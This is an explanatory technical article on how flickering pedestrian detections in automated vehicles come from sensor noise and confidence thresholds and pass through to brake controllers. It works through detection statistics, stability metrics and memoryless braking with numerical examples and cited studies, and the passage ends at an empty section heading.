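# Flickering pedestrian detections in automated vehicles and the design of fail-safe braking

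## What is a flickering detection, and how does it reach the brakes?

Automated vehicles detect pedestrians with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software processes the readings many times a second, producing a new list of the objects around the vehicle each time. One sensor reading, together with the software's output for it, is a frame. Engineers use the term flicker when a detection, or the class label attached to it, repeatedly changes between frames although the object itself has not changed. For example, a pedestrian in plain view may appear in the list, drop out and come back.

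Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a woman who is crossing the road 30 metres ahead, and its software lists the objects it detects in each frame, at ten frames a second. The list includes her for the first three frames, omits her for the next three, includes her for two, omits her for one and includes her again in the tenth. She walks at the same pace in full view throughout. The controller, the part of the software that commands the brakes, runs in a loop. At each step, or tick, it reads its inputs and issues a command. If it uses only the latest frame, it brakes for 0.3 seconds, releases for 0.3, brakes for 0.2, releases for 0.1 and brakes again. A seemingly more cautious controller, which waits for four detections in a row and restarts its count after every miss, would do worse, because it would not brake at all during that second, in which the car covers almost 14 metres.

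### From the sensor to the brake

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a compact notation for the path from street to brake. The world W is the set of objects that are really there. Sensing and perception turn it into an object map, the set of objects that the system reports in each frame. A driving policy, DP, reads the map and produces the vehicle's response R. If E stands for the error in perception, then

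object map = W + E, and R = DP(W + E).

The policy cannot access W separately from the errors in the map, so any error in the map affects the decision unless a later stage filters it out.

A single frame passes through several stages on the way to the brakes. The sensor takes a reading, in which a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few camera pixels or lidar points. A detector, usually a trained neural network, then searches the reading for objects. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the output as a two- or three-dimensional box with a category, such as pedestrian or truck, and a confidence score, which measures how likely the category is to be correct.

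The software then applies a confidence threshold, keeping boxes that score above it and discarding the rest. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026), an energy-saving system for detecting objects in video, uses a threshold of 0.5. If a pedestrian scored 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in four successive frames, the output would read present, present, absent, present, even though her score barely changed. Taherin and colleagues point out that a single-image detector scores every frame independently, so partial occlusion, motion blur, or a change in light or apparent size can briefly push a visible object's score below the threshold.

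The surviving boxes usually go to a tracker, which combines them into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position and velocity built from many frames. If the detector misses the object in one frame, the tracker can continue the track by predicting the object's position. A badly chosen tracking rule can lengthen the gap instead. If the tracker deletes a track after one miss and then requires several new detections before it reports the object again, a single bad frame removes the pedestrian from the output for several frames.

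The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from the result. Many vehicles also have a separate emergency function, autonomous emergency braking. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, defines this in its *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2019) as braking that the vehicle applies automatically when it detects a likely collision, to reduce speed and potentially avoid the collision. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) examines a design for a vehicle with no driver to take over, in which emergency braking is independent of normal braking. Sensors feed a state estimator, which combines their data into a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings and passes it to the emergency controller. When the gap to an obstacle falls below a threshold that varies with speed, weather and road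 surface, the controller sends the brakes a force command between 0 and 100 per cent. The vehicle slows, the sensors measure the new situation, and the loop starts again.

If a pedestrian's detection score falls below the threshold early in the chain, no later stage will register her unless it has stored her earlier detections or receives them from a stage that has.

### Four kinds of fault

Piazzoni and colleagues sort perception errors into four kinds, and flicker can involve any of them. A miss, or false negative, is a frame in which the system does not report a real object. A ghost, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), ghosts can cause unwanted braking, while misses can cause a vehicle not to brake when it should.

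Sometimes the detector keeps a box around the object but the class label alternates, for example between pedestrian and cyclist. This may do no harm. Piazzoni and colleagues question how much the error matters if the vehicle brakes for a perceived pedestrian who is actually a cyclist. It matters much more when later software uses the label to predict how the object will move or to decide whether boxes in consecutive frames belong to the same object. Software that starts a new track whenever the label changes loses the history it needs to estimate the object's speed.

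A jittering position is harder to notice because the pedestrian stays on the list, but her box shifts or changes size from frame to frame even though she hasn't moved. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) treats steadiness of the box's centre, steadiness of its size and proportions, and continuity over time as separate properties, and shows that two detectors with the same accuracy score can differ in stability. Much of the harm from jitter comes from errors in estimated speed. If a box jumps 0.3 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the apparent speed is 3 metres per second. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) uses about the same figure as the typical difference in speed between a stationary pedestrian and a moving one, so the jump, taken at face value, is enough to make a standing person appear to be moving.

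These faults can overlap. A large position error can count as both a miss and a ghost, because the system detects no one where the pedestrian is standing and reports her somewhere else. An error in distance or speed that makes a dangerous scene look safe has much the same effect as a miss.

Any of these errors can be transient or permanent, but only transient errors count as flicker. Two detectors can each miss a pedestrian in five frames out of ten, with one missing every other frame and the other missing five in a row. Their detection rates are the same, but the longest gap, or run of consecutive misses of the same object, is one frame for the first detector and five for the second. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that in fast-changing surroundings, a long gap may matter more than the average error over the same period.

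When a detection flickers out, the software can still use the fact that it detected the pedestrian a moment ago. There may be no earlier detection to use if dirt covers a camera lens or a pedestrian's score never reaches the threshold, and the vehicle then needs some other source of evidence.

### Time to collision and stopping distance

Whether a gap is dangerous depends on how much time and road the vehicle has left. Two formulas cover most of what is needed.

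Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. UN Regulation 131, which covers emergency braking in heavy vehicles and which the European Union publishes on EUR-Lex, its database of law, uses the same definition and applies it "at an instant in time". For the woman 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it is

30 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 2.2 seconds.

The pedestrian is walking across the road, so the closing speed is practically the car's own speed. The formula assumes that this speed stays constant. It also requires a distance, which is missing when a frame fails to detect her. The software must then handle the empty value, and the carelessly designed controller in the opening example treats it as an absence of danger.

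Stopping distance follows from ordinary mechanics. A vehicle that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). At 13.9 metres per second, with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, this gives

13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres.

Because the speed is squared, the same car would need four times the braking distance at 100 km/h. The formula covers only the distance travelled under full braking. At 13.9 metres per second, each tenth of a second of delay before then, whether in the software or while the brakes build up force, adds about 1.4 metres.

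By the two formulas, the car in the opening example travels 13.9 of the 30 metres if the controller spends the whole second waiting for four detections in a row. The car then needs 13.8 of the remaining 16.1 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves 2.3 metres. At that speed it covers 2.3 metres in less than two-tenths of a second, and the brakes must begin to act within that time.

### What "fail-safe" can mean for a brake

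Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that the automotive literature uses the term "fail-safe" inconsistently and proposed definitions. Under their definitions, a system is in a safe state when it does not pose an unreasonable risk. It is fail-safe, for a given combination of faults, if it stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state. A system can therefore be fail-safe against one fault but not another. A system that keeps operating safely with reduced performance is fail-degraded.

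These categories assume that a component, such as a steering motor, has a fault. A flickering detector often has none. It is working as designed when it produces a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5. The definition of a safe state still applies, because Stolte and colleagues wrote it to cover technical limitations as well as internal faults. A fail-safe response to flicker therefore keeps the risk reasonable when the evidence leaves it unclear whether a pedestrian is there.

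For a road vehicle, it is hard to find a condition that qualifies as a safe state. On a railway, a loss of air pressure in the brake line applies the brakes, and stopping is a sound default because signals keep the following train at a distance. Roads do not guarantee a stopped vehicle the same protection. Stolte and colleagues stress that one can judge whether a state is safe only by considering neighbouring systems, including other road users. The risk may still be too high even in the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to when it cannot continue safely.

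No single brake command is therefore safe whenever the software is uncertain. Releasing the brake can mean hitting the pedestrian, while braking without cause can injure passengers and surprise a driver behind. Sharma and colleagues use a standard list of the ways a command becomes unsafe: the controller does not give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Flicker can cause all of these. A miss can prevent braking, a ghost can trigger it unnecessarily, a count that keeps restarting can delay it, and a gap can end it too soon. Holding the brake through gaps prevents braking from ending too soon, but after a ghost it keeps the vehicle braking for longer than it should.

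Manufacturers have long had to trade these errors off against each other. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), abrupt emergency braking is dangerous because "someone might hit us from behind", so designers tune such systems to produce extremely few ghosts and accept more misses. The paper proposes braking earlier and more smoothly, which would surprise a following driver less and so make a false alarm less dangerous.

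The danger of phantom braking (hard braking for a hazard that does not exist) seems to vary a good deal in practice. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stepped up an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks. Its notice, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), describes emergency braking that may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly, "resulting in a hazard to other motorists". The agency had reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the alleged defect. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. The notice does not give the number of rear-end crashes. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph.

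The agency took a milder view of Tesla cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into unexpected slowing under adaptive cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, covering some 695,000 vehicles. This slowing is separate from emergency braking. Complaints typically described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. The agency identified no collisions and cited a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect. That record is only partly reassuring for driverless vehicles, because the people who complained had typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. In a driverless vehicle, the software has to recognize that the hazard was false and release the brakes.

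## How does sensor noise make a pedestrian appear and vanish?

A detector gives even a motionless pedestrian a slightly different confidence score in each frame. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) attribute this instability to sensor noise, slight changes in the scene, the sensitivity of the detection model, and computing operations that do not always return the same result. They say it is common even in highly accurate detectors. The variation matters most when the pedestrian's score is close to the confidence threshold.

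### Crossing the threshold

Suppose the software keeps boxes that score at least 0.5. A pedestrian's scores average 0.55 and scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.45 and 0.65. The share of frames that miss her is

p = Φ((threshold − mean) ÷ standard deviation) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. She is missing from about 31 per cent of frames even though her average score is above the threshold.

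The output flips whenever a miss follows a detection or a detection follows a miss. If the frames are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the chance of a miss in the next, the chance of a flip between two frames is

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43.

At ten frames a second, the output flips about four times a second. If the pedestrian's scores average 0.75 instead, the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The detector then misses her in 0.6 per cent of frames, and the output flips about once every 8 seconds.

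A pedestrian whose scores average 0.25 also produces one flip about every 8 seconds, because the detector almost never reports her. Flicker is worst when the mean score equals the threshold, at five flips a second. As a car approaches, her image grows and her mean score usually rises past the threshold, so the detector at first misses her steadily, then flickers, then reports her steadily. If the mean rose from 0.35 to 0.65 as the car went from 60 metres away to 40, the worst of the flicker would last about 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h.

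Lowering the threshold moves the band further from the car without removing it. It also lets in more false detections, which flicker for the same reason. A rubbish bag that scores 0.45 on average, with the same scatter, appears as a pedestrian in 31 per cent of frames and flips about four times a second. Reducing the noise helps only up to a point. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 would cut the share of frames that miss the pedestrian from 31 to 16 per cent, and her flips from 4.3 to 2.7 a second.

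In a recorded drive described by Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, a camera detector first found one pedestrian when the time to collision was 2.5 seconds and lost her at about 2.25 seconds. The apparent motion of the pixels inside her bounding box changed abruptly at about the same moment, which may mean something partly hid her. The researchers used a modest detector to get a variety of failures to study, so the example does not show how often a production system would lose a pedestrian this way.

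### Noise in cameras

In low light, each pixel collects few photons, and the number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is the square root of N. For 10,000 photons that is 100, or 1 per cent. For 100 photons it is 10, or 10 per cent, which can exceed the difference in brightness between a dark coat and the road behind it.

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture if anything moves. If a car is turning at 20 degrees a second and the exposure lasts one-fiftieth of a second, the camera rotates by 0.4 degrees during the exposure. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away spans 0.57 degrees, so the blur is about 70 per cent as wide as she is. When the car straightens out, the blur disappears and her detection score may recover.

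Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) explain in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* that direct sun can also drive pixels to their maximum value, which makes the objects in a scene harder to distinguish. Cameras adjust their exposure automatically, but this takes time, so a pedestrian may be washed out for several frames after a car leaves a tunnel.

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how much these effects together reduce accuracy. Detectors that had done well on still images of traffic signs lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy when run on the videos the images came from. The causes they list are motion blur, passing obstructions, sudden changes in light such as oncoming headlights, and distortion from cameras that record an image row by row. Their comparison does not separate these causes, and it used signs rather than pedestrians. Still, it suggests that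 accuracy on selected still images is a poor predictor of accuracy on frames from a moving car's camera.

### Noise in lidar and radar

Lidar sends out its pulses in a grid of directions. Take a grid with a spacing of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, and a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall. At 50 metres she covers 0.57 by 1.95 degrees, so the number of pulses that hit her is about

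(0.57 ÷ 0.2) × (1.95 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 14.

At 100 metres both angles halve, which leaves 3 or 4.

Those figures are averages. At 100 metres the pedestrian is about 1.4 grid columns wide and 2.4 rows tall. Depending on where the pulses land, they may hit her in one or two columns and two or three rows, so she returns between two and six points. A slight pitch or sway of the car can change the count.

Dark clothing reflects little light, so some lidar pulses never return to the sensor. In heavy rain, water droplets can prevent lidar from detecting objects (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). Fog weakens each pulse on the way out and on the way back, and droplets close to the sensor can produce their own reflections, which may appear as objects that aren't there.

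A lost return matters more when there are fewer to begin with. Suppose that 30 per cent of returns drop out at random and that the detector needs at least three to recognize a pedestrian. At 50 metres, where 14 pulses hit her, fewer than three come back in about one frame in 40,000. At 100 metres, where only four hit her, this happens in about one frame in three.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in real lidar recordings. Detections became steadier as the number of points on an object increased, until the improvement levelled off at about 125 points. With the grid in the example, a pedestrian returns 125 points only within about 17 metres.

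Radar can miss a pedestrian when echoes from different parts of the body, such as the torso, arms and legs, cancel out at the receiver. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres. If one of two equally strong reflecting points moves a millimetre closer to the radar, its echo travels two millimetres less, or about half a wavelength, and two echoes that had reinforced each other now cancel out. In the standard model of an object with many reflecting points of similar strength, the power of the echo falls below half its average in 39 per cent of readings and below a tenth in almost 10 per cent. Radar software also applies a threshold, so it misses the pedestrian when the echo fades too far.

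A walking person's limbs move by centimetres between frames, which is many radar wavelengths, so whether the signal fades in one frame has little effect on whether it fades in the next. Radar fading therefore fits the earlier assumption of independent frames fairly well, but most of the other causes of flicker do not.

### Why misses come in runs

When a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it is more likely to miss her in the next because the cause persists. A dark coat at night is just as dark in the next frame, low sun stays in the same part of the image as long as the car keeps its heading, and a parked van may hide her legs for a second or more.

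To extend the earlier calculation, let r be the correlation between one frame's outcome and the next, where 0 means independence and 1 means the outcome never changes. After a miss, the chance of another miss rises from p to p + r(1 − p). The flip rate is multiplied by 1 − r, and the average gap lasts 1 ÷ ((1 − p)(1 − r)) frames.

With p at 0.31 and independent frames, the average gap is about 1.4 frames, and the chance that any given five consecutive frames all miss the pedestrian is 0.3 per cent. With r at 0.8, the miss rate is still 31 per cent and the flips fall from 4.3 to about 0.9 a second. But the average gap grows to about seven frames, or 0.7 seconds, and the chance of five consecutive misses rises to 17 per cent. The output flickers less, but these longer gaps are more likely to delay or interrupt braking. A safety calculation that treats frames as independent would underestimate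 the chance of a half-second gap by a factor of about 60.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, measured a correlated error with a known rhythm. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with red and blue emergency lights, first with the lights off and then with them flashing. They then ran four widely used detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it swung widely and at times fell below 0.4. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

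To test whether the lights determined how often the scores fluctuated, Feldman and colleagues filmed a set of blue lights with another camera and analysed how strongly the scores fluctuated at each frequency. All four detectors showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, as did a light sensor pointed at the lamps. One cycle at that rate lasts 0.77 seconds, or nearly eight frames at ten frames a second. If the flash held the score below the threshold for half of each cycle, each gap in detection would last about four frames, and the gaps would recur for as long as the lights flashed.

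The size of the effect varied with the lights. One detector still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames under the blue set, but scored it below 0.4 in a fifth of frames under the red and blue set. The effect was worse in the dark, where that detector's lowest score in a test at five metres was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight. Three standard trackers did not make up for the losses.

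The study was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles, but it does not establish that flashing lights caused them. The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, and they note that investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. They also tested only car detection. Police officers and paramedics often stand beside such lights at night, so a similar test with pedestrians would be useful. Part of the problem appears fixable, since adding a filter that removes flare and a second detector trained on pictures with emergency lights raised average confidence on two detectors by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33.

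Some errors persist much longer than a flash cycle. Cummings and colleagues drove three cars of the same model towards an inflatable pedestrian crossing a test track, at 40 mph in bright sun. Two of the cars first displayed the pedestrian at an average distance of about 190 to 225 feet. The third did so 70 to 100 feet later, a delay of 1.2 to 1.7 seconds at that speed. The researchers recorded when an icon appeared on the dashboard, so they could not see how the detections behaved from frame to frame. Still, if a car is consistently late, averaging over its successive frames will not remove the error.

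### When confidence falls as the car approaches

The score often rises steadily as the car gets closer. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology looked for conditions in which it does not.

In one test, five camera detectors scored the same pictures of a stop sign. Scores below 0.20 counted as zero. The test used the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, which served as a rough measure of disagreement. Five scores of 0.54 have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of zero. Three scores of 0.9 and two of zero have the same mean, but a standard deviation of 0.44.

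The researchers tested whether the mean confidence reached 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, and then stayed there. For a car at 30 mph on a dry road, they put the stopping distance, including reaction time, at 25.55 metres. They required the confidence to stay there because a sudden drop might lead the car's decision software to stop braking too early.

The first set of driving-simulator scenes combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenes (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenes used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs. In many of the scenes, the mean rose smoothly and passed 0.75 early enough. Of the weather conditions, fog and low sun had the worst effects.

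In other scenes, confidence sometimes fell as the car approached. On a rainy night, with a parked ambulance partly covering the sign, mean confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres and fell to 0.55 at about 14 before it recovered. By then the car was already well inside its stopping distance. Confidence also fell in clear daylight, where a sign with altered colour, texture and contrast scored about 0.65 at 35 metres and 0.15 at 32. The mean rose to 0.70 at 23 metres, fell to 0.42 at 17, and settled only at about 8 metres. During the first drop, the spread between the detectors narrowed because all of them gave the sign a low score, so agreement among detectors is poor evidence that the road is clear.

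The researchers also drove a real car towards a sign that a person was partly blocking. At about 10 mph, the mean stayed above 0.75 from 28 metres to about 12, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres. It was back above 0.75 at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance. The driver was slowing towards 5 mph, so the loss lasted roughly a second. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance.

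These cases were selected, so they do not show how often such reversals happen. The simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, and the detectors were trained on general photographs, so a production system might score differently. The mean of five detectors is also smoother than the output of any one of them. Even so, the road test at 10 mph counts against any design that assumes an object detected at 28 metres will also be detected at 10 metres. A pedestrian stepping past a parked van can be partly hidden in the same way as the sign was.

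### Measuring flicker

The simplest measures of flicker are the number of flips per second and the length of the longest gap. Either can mislead when used alone. The table gives four invented examples, each lasting one second at ten frames a second, with 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss.

| Sequence | Misses | Flips | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 4 | 7 | 0.1 s |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 s |
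| 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 s |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 s |

The first three sequences have the same miss rate. Down the table, the number of flips decreases while the longest gap grows, and a detector that never finds the pedestrian has no flips.

Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, does not measure flicker. To calculate it, an evaluator pools the boxes from all frames, ranks them by confidence, and checks at each point in the ranking how many boxes are correct and how many real objects they cover. Shuffling the frames of a video therefore leaves the result unchanged. The calculation also has no fixed confidence threshold, so the scores of 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 that made the pedestrian flicker in the earlier example still give perfect average precision if every false box scores lower.

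Wang and colleagues designed a stability index for three-dimensional detectors to fill this gap. It compares an object's boxes in two consecutive frames, after removing the object's real motion:

SI = C × (L + E + H) ÷ 3.

C measures how steady the confidence score is. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the change in score to the range that the detector's scores normally cover, with a minimum of zero. L, E and H measure how steady the box's location, size and heading are. Each is calculated by letting the two boxes differ only in that property, then dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover together.

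Suppose a pedestrian's score falls from 0.56 to 0.48 and the detector's normal range is 0.8. Then C is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9. If her box, half a metre wide, also jumps 0.3 metres sideways, the old and new boxes overlap by 0.2 metres out of a combined width of 0.8, so L is 0.25. With size and heading unchanged, the index is 0.9 × 2.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.68. The same jump on a car 1.8 metres wide would give an L of 0.71. This is one reason detectors score lower on pedestrians. On a large set of recorded drives, the eleven detectors that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 62 and 75 out of 100 for pedestrians and between 80 and 85 for vehicles.

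The formula also has no detection threshold, so a drop in confidence from 0.56 to 0.48, which makes the pedestrian vanish, changes the index much less than a drop from 0.95 to 0.65, which leaves her in view. The index can therefore supplement a count of flips and gaps at the threshold the vehicle uses, but not replace it.

More accurate pedestrian detectors are usually steadier, although Wang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy have no evident correlation. Calculated from their pedestrian results for eleven detectors, the correlation between the stability index and average precision (in a version that also takes heading into account) is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. There are exceptions, such as TransFusion and VoxelNeXt, which have almost the same accuracy for pedestrians, at 76.5 and 76.2, but stability scores of 69.1 and 74.7.

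A detector can be stable and still be wrong. If a box is a metre to the left of the pedestrian in every frame, its location is steady, and the index does not penalize it as long as the evaluation still matches the box to her. A system that labels her a signpost in every frame has no label flicker. In the track tests by Cummings and colleagues, cars of a second model showed no flicker because they gave no sign of detecting the inflatable pedestrian in any of 120 runs.

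Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, makes the same point about drones, whose software assigns a class such as road or building to every pixel. He notes that repeated observations can consistently support the wrong class. His measurements also show that the result depends on how changes are counted. When he compared the same pixel position in consecutive frames, an average of 30 per cent of pixels changed class. Camera movement caused part of that change, and the figure was 26 per cent after he matched pixels to fixed points in the scene. Points that the drone observed only once scored as perfectly stable because there was nothing to compare them with. For pedestrians, too, an evaluator has to match detections to the same person across many frames before a count of flips is informative.

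Training a detector to be more stable can make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector with an extra penalty for errors that differed between two views of the same object. When both views came from the same frame, pedestrian stability rose from 68.4 to 71.9 and accuracy from 69.5 to 70.2. When the views could be up to 16 frames apart, stability rose to 73.1, but accuracy fell to 67.8. They suggest that an object's appearance can change a lot over that many frames, so forcing the detector to treat the views alike makes it less accurate.

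## Why can short gaps defeat a controller that reacts to each tick?

A memoryless controller works out its brake command from the latest frame alone, as the first controller in the opening example did. In symbols, the command at tick t is

u(t) = f(z(t)),

where z(t) is the list of objects at that tick. A controller with memory uses f(z(t), s(t)), where s(t) is something it has stored, such as an earlier detection or the fact that it is already braking. Without s(t), a pedestrian who was on the list a tenth of a second ago has no more influence on the brakes than one who was never there.

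A controller that reacts to each tick is easy to test, because the same input always produces the same output, and it releases the brakes as soon as a false detection disappears. But it also releases them whenever detection of a real pedestrian drops out, so it cannot avoid losing stopping distance in every gap.

### Braking on every other tick

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, with a pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead. The detector produces ten frames a second, the controller runs one tick per frame, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared whenever the latest frame includes her. If every frame does, the car stops in

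10² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 metres,

with 3.7 metres to spare.

Now suppose that she appears only in alternate frames. The car brakes half the time, so its average deceleration is 3 metres per second squared and it needs 16.7 metres to stop. Its speed v when it reaches her is given by

v² = 10² − 2 × 3 × 12 = 28,

so it hits her at 5.3 metres per second, or 19 km/h. In the second and a half before the impact, the detector found her about eight times and never lost her for more than a tenth of a second.

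The car may even accelerate in the gaps, which is worse than only releasing the brake. When the road ahead appears clear, a car's speed control normally tries to return to its set speed. If this car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in the gaps, its average deceleration falls to 1.5 metres per second squared, and it hits the pedestrian at 8 metres per second.

To stop within 12 metres, the car must decelerate at an average of 10² ÷ (2 × 12), or about 4.2 metres per second squared. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it must do so in at least 69 per cent of ticks if it coasts in the gaps, and in 80 per cent if it accelerates. The pedestrian whose scores averaged 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5 went undetected in 31 per cent of frames, so a car that coasted in the gaps would on average stop almost exactly where she is standing. Braking harder helps, but if a pedestrian were detected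 only in alternate frames, the car would have to brake at 8.3 metres per second squared each time, more than the 7 assumed earlier for hard braking on a dry road.

A gap of a given length uses up the most road when it comes early, because the car coasts through it at a higher speed. At the start, when the car is moving at 10 metres per second, a single gap of 0.37 seconds uses up the spare 3.7 metres. Once the car has slowed to 5 metres per second, that takes 0.73 seconds. Detections are also more likely to flicker when the pedestrian is far away, which is when braking begins.

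Real brakes also respond with a delay. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models this as a first-order lag,

da/dt = (commanded deceleration − a) ÷ τ,

where a is the actual deceleration and the time constant τ is the time the brakes take to cover about 63 per cent of the change. With a τ of 0.2 seconds, steady braking still stops the car in 10.2 metres. With alternate detections, the car now hits the pedestrian at 6.3 metres per second instead of 5.3, mainly because the first braking takes effect late.

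The result is much worse if the brakes build up force more slowly than they release it. Suppose that τ is 0.2 seconds for applying the brakes and 0.05 for releasing them. In each tenth of a second of braking, the force builds only part of the way, and in the next tenth it almost vanishes. The deceleration never exceeds 2.6 metres per second squared and averages only 1.3, so the car hits her at more than 8 metres per second even though it never accelerates. These time constants are invented, and whether a particular brake releases faster than it builds would have to be measured. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes tests that separately timed the pressure rise to 135 bar and the fall back to zero in an electronically controlled hydraulic brake.

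A memoryless controller can make the brakes chatter even with a perfect detector. Suppose it brakes whenever the time to collision is 1.2 seconds or less, as it is at the start of the example (12 ÷ 10 = 1.2). When the car has slowed to 4.4 metres per second, it is 5.3 metres from the pedestrian. The time to collision is back at 1.2 seconds and rising, so the controller releases the brake. A moment later the time to collision falls below the limit and the controller brakes again. This cycle repeats as the car creeps towards the pedestrian, though it does not hit her.

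With ghosts, the lack of memory has mixed effects. The rubbish bag that appeared as a pedestrian in 31 per cent of frames would slow the car by nearly 2 metres per second every second, in a series of jolts. But an isolated ghost that lasts one frame slows it by only 0.6 metres per second in total. *MTBF Model for AVs* estimates that a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway and braking at 8 metres per second squared for a ghost that lasts a full second would cause a rear-end crash with severe or fatal injuries only if the next car were less than 20 metres behind, which at that speed is just over half a second. So for a car with traffic behind it, a gap of a few frames can be more dangerous than a ghost of the same length, though a controller that keeps braking after the ghost has gone loses the advantage of braking only briefly.

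### Jittery braking in a real car

*Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* (Nguyen, Rahman and Morris, 2022) reports this kind of braking on a real car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ, had a webcam and a pedestrian detector that also estimated distance from a single image. The camera was on a rack that stuck out from the side of the car, so the pedestrian could stand clear of the car's path and still appear to be in front of it. The car approached at about 8 metres per second (18 mph) and was set to stop 5 metres from the pedestrian.

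The brakes "rapidly engaged and disengaged" as the car slowed. It stopped safely, but about a metre closer to the pedestrian than in a simulation with a clean signal. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the jitter to noise in the estimated distance. The controller acted on each new distance as it arrived, with no tracker to smooth it, so the brakes could jitter even while the pedestrian stayed in the list.

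Their formulas show why a small error had such a large effect. The controller sets a target speed of

0.8 × e + 0.1 × (rate of change of e),

where e is the distance to the intended stopping point in metres. It then commands a force, in newtons, of 10,000 times the difference between the target speed and the actual speed. Suppose that the distance estimate jumps by 0.3 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart. The first term changes by 0.24 and the second by 0.3, so the target speed changes by 0.54 metres per second and the force by 5,400 newtons. For a car of 1,725 kilograms that is a change in deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared, enough to switch moderate braking off altogether. More than half of the change comes from the second term, which is there to make the stop smoother.

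The car's speed, by contrast, fell smoothly. A tenth of a second of braking at 6 metres per second squared changes the speed by only 0.6 metres per second, so a plot of speed can look smooth while the brakes are switching on and off. To find the problem, an evaluator has to record the brake command as well.

The missing metre is weaker evidence. The researchers think the noise may explain it, but they also found that the same brake command slowed the real and simulated cars by different amounts, so brake calibration may account for part of the difference. The test shows that a noisy signal can reach a real car's brakes almost unfiltered, but it was run at low speed with plenty of room, so it does not show that this leads to a collision.

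### Losing the car ahead

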